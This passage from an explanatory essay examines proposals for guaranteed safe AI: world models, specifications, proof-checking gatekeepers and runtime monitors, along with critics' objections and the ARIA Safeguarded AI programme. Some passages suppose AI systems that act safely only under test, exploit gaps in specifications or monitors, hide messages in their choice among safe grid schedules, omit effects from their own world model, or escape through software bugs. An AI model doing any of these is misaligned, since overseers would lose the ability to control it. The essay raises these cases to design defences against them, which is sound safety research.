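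Heavier rain could still make the tank overflow before the monitor's next measurement, so Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety after a deviation only if the engineers know a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor still detects deviations when it takes measurements, and the fallback then reduces the danger as far as possible. But the monitor can miss a brief surge between measurements.

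A monitor replaces the assumption that the model is exactly right with the weaker assumption that it is never wrong by more than a known amount between checks. Measurements can refute this assumption but not confirm it. But engineers may be able to make it true by design, for example by covering the tank and leaving an opening too small to let in more than 0.1 litres per second.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended this approach from models to executable programs. Their system turns a verified model into a verified controller with monitors. Safety then depends mainly on whether the physical model is accurate, which the monitors check during operation. They tested the system on ordinary robotics hardware.

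A monitor is of little use if no safe fallback exists or if the evidence comes too late. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an insulin pump cannot remove a dose it has already delivered. In the clinic where diagnoses arrive after 30 days, an alarm can prevent a wrong prediction for the next patient, but doctors may already have acted on a month of bad predictions.

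## The argument for guaranteed safe AI, premise by premise

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI combine proofs made in advance with runtime monitors, as the water-tank controller does, but for far more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a family of research agendas that several of its 17 authors were already pursuing.

### World model, specification and verifier

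In their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI, or one particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that provably converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

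Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, as with the ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It needs a world model to check outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every possible future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. The model should also overestimate the range of effects where that is feasible.

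In many versions, the powerful AI can only propose actions, each with a proof. A small program called a gatekeeper carries out an action only if its proof is valid. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI, because a sound proof checker rejects any invalid proof, regardless of who wrote it.

The approaches differ mainly in their world models. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 to base proofs on the laws of physics, and to build AI infrastructure from chips, sensors and memory devices that each come with a proof. Yoshua Bengio's variant keeps many theories of the world and weights them by probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. They put learned simulators that nobody can interpret near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications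 of physics higher still.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that dangerous AI needs safety guarantees because testing cannot give enough assurance. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Testing also relies on strong assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. By the 3/n rule, the test supports only an upper bound of about three failures per million miles, with 95% confidence. The test no longer supports even that bound if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. An AI that can recognise a test might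 also behave well only during testing. These points show that testing cannot replace proof, but not that the assumptions behind a proof are any safer.

### From a proof to a limit on risk

To conclude from such a proof that an AI is safe in the real world, a user needs five premises:

1. The specification captures the harm that people want to prevent.
2. The world model includes every relevant effect, or overestimates it.
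3. The verifier is sound and can handle systems of realistic size.
4. The deployed system is the one that the verifier checked.
5. If the world model is wrong, a monitor notices in time and the system has a safe fallback.

Let b be the limit on risk in the proof. Since the monitor and fallback are there to catch errors in the world model, the model leads to harm only if they fail as well. The total risk is therefore at most

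b + P(wrong specification) + P(unsound verifier) + P(different system) + P(wrong model and failed fallback).

Suppose b is one in a million, and each of the next three probabilities is one in a thousand. Suppose also the model is wrong in one case in a hundred, and the fallback fails in a tenth of those cases. The limit is then about 0.004, or four thousand times b. These numbers are only illustrative, but almost all the risk again comes from the assumptions.

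Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have argued that the approach will not deliver strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down an offer to co-author it. Omohundro and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, have answered these criticisms. The disagreement is mostly about the specification and the world model.

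### Writing down what counts as harm

Control engineers routinely write specifications, such as "the drone stays inside this region". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing them becomes much harder as AI systems take on more open-ended work. A specification can use a proxy for harm that is easier to define and usually linked to it, but the link may break when an AI optimises for the proxy. For example, a system that must keep the number of reported injuries low could meet its specification by making injuries harder to report.

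This makes the specification failures described earlier more dangerous. The engineers who proved that ACAS Xu turned away in the last second before a collision were not trying to get a bad system approved, but a capable AI pursuing some other goal might search for the actions that a weak specification permits.

Ammann replies that the specification need not describe everything people value. It can forbid certain states and leave the AI's usefulness to a separate requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues add that engineers can often define safety for a whole system even if they cannot define it for the parts. For example, nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car keeps at least two metres from every object" is easy to formalise, and it covers pedestrians without having to identify them.

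The reply works well when the harm consists of physical states that people can list. Critics can also read the specification and look for gaps, which they cannot do with goals hidden in a neural network, but they may miss some.

People must also decide how much risk to accept. The 2024 definition requires the specification to reflect society's risk criteria, ideally set through collective deliberation. A verifier can check a limit of one death in a million hours as easily as one in a billion, but it can't determine which limit is acceptable.

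### A world model that leaves nothing out

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal errors would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

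Ammann replies that a model can support a proof without being precise. Let W be the set of things that could really happen after an action, and M the set that the model allows. If M contains everything in W, and everything in M is acceptable, then everything that could really happen is acceptable. A model is called an overapproximation when M contains everything in W. For instance, it might allow any temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

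Dickson also considered whether anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. Ammann answered that simulating a human body is unnecessary. A virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone, so it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it through the surface of a cell. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

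Ammann is right that overapproximation removes the need for a perfect simulation. But the model has to overapproximate every relevant kind of harm, and this one covers only infection. A DNA sequence could instead encode a toxin. If the model leaves toxins out, M does not contain everything in W, however conservative the model is about viruses.

Omohundro would avoid most of the biology by having a safety board approve a list of sequences and requiring a proof that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This illustrates a more general reply to the critics, that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify rather than verify systems as they find them. A proof is much more plausible here because it has to cover only a list and some hardware. However, the board would still have to judge, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

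Overapproximation can also make a system too cautious to be useful. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop and covers a negligible distance while braking. If nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot can always stop before anyone reaches it, as long as it keeps 2 metres from everyone. To allow for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, it would have to keep 10 metres away, which would make it useless in a busy building. The owner will want the model that assumes the lower speed, but that model excludes people who run.

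Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find overapproximations of complex settings that are both correct and narrow enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using probabilities where good estimates exist and sets of possible behaviours elsewhere, especially for people. They think an accurate, interpretable model of human behaviour may be impossible, since it would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. A set of possible behaviours is easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to leave out.

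They also show how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose each step lasts one second and ε is one in a million. The formula gives 99.99% for 100 seconds and about 92% for a day, but practically zero for a year. The system might still run safely all year, but the guarantee would be useless. The user also has to know ε, and the hardest part of ε to estimate comes from effects that nobody thought to include.

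Ammann suggests verifying an AI for only a short period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. Each proof then has to cover less. But repeating the same proof every 100 seconds would not stop errors from adding up over a year, so new measurements have to reveal when the model has gone wrong.

Bengio's variant deals with uncertainty by considering several theories at once. The estimated risk of an action is

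P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and predicts no harm, while another has a probability of 1% and predicts a 20% chance of harm. The estimate is 0.2%, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 0.1% would block the action. It would have allowed the action if it had used only the most likely theory.

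This is an improvement, but a theory that is not on the list contributes nothing to the sum. Exact calculation is also usually infeasible, so neural networks would have to approximate the probabilities. More training should bring the approximations closer to the right values, but a user with a limited budget needs to know how close they are now.

Tegmark and Omohundro's approach has a firmer starting point, because known physics appears to cover everything relevant to present-day AI. But nobody has enough computing power to calculate the behaviour of a power station from its elementary particles, so engineers would have to build a chain of simplified models, such as from atoms to molecules to fluids. A proof would need a limit on the error at each stage. In practice, engineers often base their simplified models on measurements rather than deriving them from more detailed models, and measurements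 can refute such a limit but not confirm it.

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains another weakness of world models that AI systems learn from data. They are good at prediction but usually leave out the operating assumptions, causal links and limits on which a safety argument depends. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects a particular car's safety, and at what point the car is outside the conditions it was validated for.

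### Whether other engineering shows that models are good enough

Defenders point out that every branch of engineering relies on imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for using models, but Dickson argues that structural engineers use them to produce estimates rather than guarantees, and then add safety margins. People also learned the failure rate by watching many bridges over many years, which they could not do for a new kind of AI if its first failure might be a catastrophe.

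Dalrymple and colleagues make two more ambitious arguments. One is that any approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, so if nobody can build an adequate model, nobody can ensure safety by other means either. All approaches do have assumptions, but some have far fewer. Keeping a computer disconnected from the internet, for example, does not require a model of everything an AI might do online.

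The other argument is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the verifier needs a model that covers every harmful effect of every action it approves, whereas the AI needs one that is right only about the plan it chooses. People might also be unable to interpret the AI's model.

Observation can therefore refute a world model but cannot show that it is complete. The ACAS Xu analysis assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, and the pedestrian planners assumed that people would not react, or would react only within a known limit. The engineers knew they were making these assumptions. Effects that nobody has thought of are more worrying, because nobody is looking for them.

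### A sound verifier, and the system it checked

The premise about the verifier is much stronger. Neural-network verifiers have issued false certificates because of rounding and ordinary bugs, but a gatekeeper avoids most of this danger because it only has to check proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this. Many people can inspect a program that small, and the same checker works for many different proofs.

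This also answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that the weights of a large neural network are far too complicated to reason about. Ammann largely agrees with him about the weights, but the proof concerns the proposed action and its effects in the world model, regardless of how the network chose that action. A person or a program still has to find the proof, and it may not exist in a usable form.

Users must also establish that the deployed system is the one that was verified. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this among the main things to check when formal verification is used as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The privacy program that added 4,096 times too little noise is a severe example of a mismatch.

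Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that its circuits match those in the proof, or how someone using a chatbot over the internet could know which program is answering. Ammann suggests attaching the proof to the system cryptographically. For software, this can be a finite check. A user with access to the machine can compare the cryptographic hash of the running program, a short fingerprint computed from its file, with the hash of the verified program.

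Hardware is more difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys the hardware needs to prove its identity. Buyers would then have to trust the sensors and the factory that made them. Inspectors can look for faults and hidden components, but an inspection that finds none doesn't prove that a chip matches its design.

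### When the model turns out to be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for self-driving cars includes monitors that check whether conditions still fit the world model, and start a backup action if conditions are about to stop fitting it. The backup has to meet fewer safety requirements, under weaker assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This is too strong, because the guarantee holds only while the world model fits, and the monitors check whether it does. He is right, though, that someone who hears "guaranteed safe" may not realise how much depends on the backup.

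Ammann describes a design with two controllers. The advanced controller may take any action that leaves the simpler backup controller able to bring the system to safety. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead, instead of proving that the advanced controller is safe forever.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The system checks the road every tenth of a second, and the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the advanced controller may continue only if at least 42 metres are clear. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. The car would then need 200 metres to stop, so a backup controller that waited until only 42 metres were clear would take over far too late.

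Here the error in the world model also disabled the fallback, because both used the same figure for the brakes. As with the separately written programs, the two failures can happen together far more often than they would if they were independent. Engineers can reduce this overlap by measuring tyre grip directly, or by using a backup that needs very few assumptions, such as driving slowly.

A capable AI with information about what the monitor measures can also search for plans whose harmful effects appear only in other quantities. Testers can try to find such plans first, but they are then in the same position as people who invent new attacks on image classifiers.

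### A power-grid controller

Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit for guaranteed safe AI, because scientists understand them well. A grid has to keep its frequency close to a target by matching supply to demand. Suppose an AI controller halves any deviation from the target every second, while ordinary changes in supply and demand add at most 0.1 hertz in either direction. If the deviation is now at most 0.2 hertz, then one second later it is at most

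0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

The same reasoning applies to every later second, so the deviation never exceeds 0.2 hertz. A real grid has thousands of changing quantities and perhaps a neural network as its controller, so this simple argument would not be enough. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann proposes neural certificates instead. An AI searches for a function that acts like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the function never rises above a certain level from one step to the next, the grid cannot leave the safe region. Finding the function may be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

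The premises about the specification and the verifier therefore look achievable if the specification is limited to frequency, voltage and the load on each line. Such a specification would not cover everything people care about. For example, a controller could keep the frequency safe by cutting off power to a district where patients depend on electric medical equipment, unless a rule forbade it.

The world model is harder. Suppose the deviation must stay below 0.8 hertz. If one large power station fails and adds 0.4 hertz to the ordinary changes, the deviation could reach 0.6, which is acceptable. If two fail in the same second, it could reach 1.0. A model in which every power station may fail at once would cover the worst case, but no controller could be safe in it. So the engineers have to exclude some combinations of failures, and a storm, a software fault or an attacker may cause one of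 those.

Grid operators have some good ways to support that choice. They know how many power stations there are and how much each produces, they have long records of failures, and they can separate equipment that might fail together. A monitor measures the grid's frequency almost immediately, and the grid has fallbacks, such as reserve batteries and disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. The guarantee would still be conditional, but an operator could state the conditions fairly precisely.

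An AI might also use its schedules to send messages. If 1,024 schedules are safe, choosing one can convey 10 bits. At one schedule every five minutes, that adds up to 2,880 bits a day, enough for a short text to an accomplice who can observe the grid. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For a grid, the operators could ask for the cheapest safe schedule and set a rule for breaking ties.

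### An agent that talks to people

The same argument is much weaker for an AI that gives advice. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and see no easy way to write the specification. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. A rule against advice that the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

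Overapproximation helps little here. If the world model allows a person to react to a message in any physically possible way, every message could lead to harm, and the only provably safe chatbot is one that never answers. To prove that a more useful chatbot is safe, the engineers have to rule out some reactions. They might assume, for example, that nobody will act on medical advice without asking a doctor, which is certainly false for some users.

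Dickson notes that an answer can affect people outside the conversation. The user can post it online, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger, and even a true statement or a real photograph can mislead people out of context. The world model would have to include anyone the answer might reach.

A monitor would also have difficulty detecting the harm, because it can watch the conversation, but the harm may happen weeks later and somewhere else. Ending the conversation as a fallback doesn't undo advice the user has already read.

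Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. The approach is meant for AI that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, perhaps because it can manipulate people. Such an AI would stay behind a gatekeeper and produce things like grid schedules and verified programs. Ammann does not present this as a complete answer to AI risk, but expects it to have broad effects through many narrow applications.

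This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. He says that advocates describe well-understood, closed settings when asked whether the approach is feasible, and the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. The value of the approach depends on how much work people are willing to give to AI restricted in this way. If most developers let their most capable systems talk to people and use the internet freely, a perfect gatekeeper for power grids would not constrain those systems.

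Proofs can still cover the software around a conversational agent. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project to build verified software for running large language models. One aim is to keep customers isolated from one another when their queries share a graphics processor. Engineers can specify "no customer's data reaches another customer" without defining harm or modelling the people involved. A proof of this property would not cover what the model tells each customer.

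### What cheaper proofs change

Proof writing looked like a serious obstacle in 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialist labour. They hoped that AI would take over much of this work, and for some kinds of software it now has, as the machine-written proofs about 123 libraries show. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one specialist in formal methods worked with a fleet of AI agents, and finds that checking their work by machine made the project more productive. It also warns that although AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce, it has not by itself made them easier to trust.

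Easily produced proofs directly support the premise that verification can scale. They also help to show that the deployed system is the verified one, since AI can now write proofs about machine code. They help much less with the world model. An AI can attempt a proof thousands of times and discard the failures because a proof checker can test each attempt immediately, but no comparable test can confirm that a world model is complete.

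AI can still help people build better models. It can search the scientific literature for effects they have missed, or construct cases that satisfy one specification but violate another. However, if the same AI helps write the model that will restrict it, it might leave out effects it intends to exploit. Ammann would use narrow AI systems as assistants and have people audit the results. The audit is essential because a gatekeeper can catch an invalid proof but can't tell when the model omits part of the world.

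The main public programme for this research, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction accordingly. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs the programme. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) promised a toolkit that would "channel any frontier AI's raw potential responsibly". ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

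Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools that let AI agents produce verified work at scale. Ammann also reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. This is a significant retreat from the original plan, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it.

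Ammann also writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding ways to help people examine specifications, find hidden assumptions and notice during operation when observations no longer fit the model. It is also looking for ways to show people outside an organisation that a proof applies to the system in front of them. Ammann also lists as an open question whether AI systems will remain reliable and steerable enough to do much of the formal work. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it has little time to answer these questions.

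Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where the prospects are best. An earlier American programme, HACMS, built verified components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including components on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Software also has exact rules, so a world model of it can be much more complete than one of a city or a human body.

Others have chosen similar targets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It expects proofs to secure large parts of the infrastructure around AI but not to remove every risk. In June 2026 the American research organisation RAND published a study that, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on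 which AI runs. Verified infrastructure could stop an AI from escaping through a software bug, or a thief from using such a bug to steal the AI's weights. It would not stop an AI from doing harm with access its operators had deliberately given it.
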